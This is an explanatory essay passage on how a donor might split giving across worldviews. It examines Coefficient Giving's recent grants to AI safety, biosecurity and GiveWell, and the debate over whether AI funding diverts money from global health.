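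The main weakness of the approach is that nobody knows how to set the shares. Suppose a donor divides $1 billion equally between people alive now, animals and the far future, and the far-future share of $333 million goes to AI. If she then decides that saving lives and raising incomes represent two different outlooks, there are four shares and AI gets $250 million, although she has learned nothing about AI. Basing each share on her credence in that outlook avoids this problem, because dividing an outlook also divides the credence. But she then needs precise credences, which evidence can't settle. Chappell admits that the shares are partly arbitrary and considers this a real drawback. He is also unsure whether an outlook with higher stakes should get more money, since longtermism could then end up with all of it again.

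Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one example of such a split. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants have grown from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

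Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations this year is roughly equal to what it expects to commit to AI safety. Global health as a whole gets more. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) also describes increases across the rest of that portfolio. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million, for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It describes the $276 million for nets in the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell, as its largest grant ever.

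This funder's money for AI and for health grew in the same year, which is weak evidence against the distraction claim. But nobody can observe how much would have gone to health if the funder had never worried about AI.

No fixed formula produced the near-equal amounts. GiveWell reported that the $175 million Coefficient Giving first planned to give through it would have been a little over 10 per cent of the funder's giving for the year. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and attributes it mainly to the larger donations it expects from its main backers and others. It also wants the last dollar it gives through GiveWell to do as much good as the last dollar it spends on its other health work. Its minimum standard is now roughly a year of healthy life for every $100. That standard ranks health grants against one another, so it can't determine how much should go to AI.

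Its leaders disagree about how much diversification matters here. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, sees GiveWell's safer and better-tested grants as a modestly valuable way to diversify. Otis Reid, who runs the global health side, thinks comparing cost-effectiveness already accounts for that benefit.

Outsiders disagree with the split as well. In *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, Dalva calls the gift to GiveWell a bad decision because he expects donations to do much more good over ten years in areas such as AI and biosecurity. One participant in the discussion of *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* would prefer more variety within global health, including other evaluators and research that measures benefits by how people rate their own lives. A funder that diversifies could accept Dalva's estimate and still keep its health budget, because it divides its money so that no single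 outlook determines where all of it goes.
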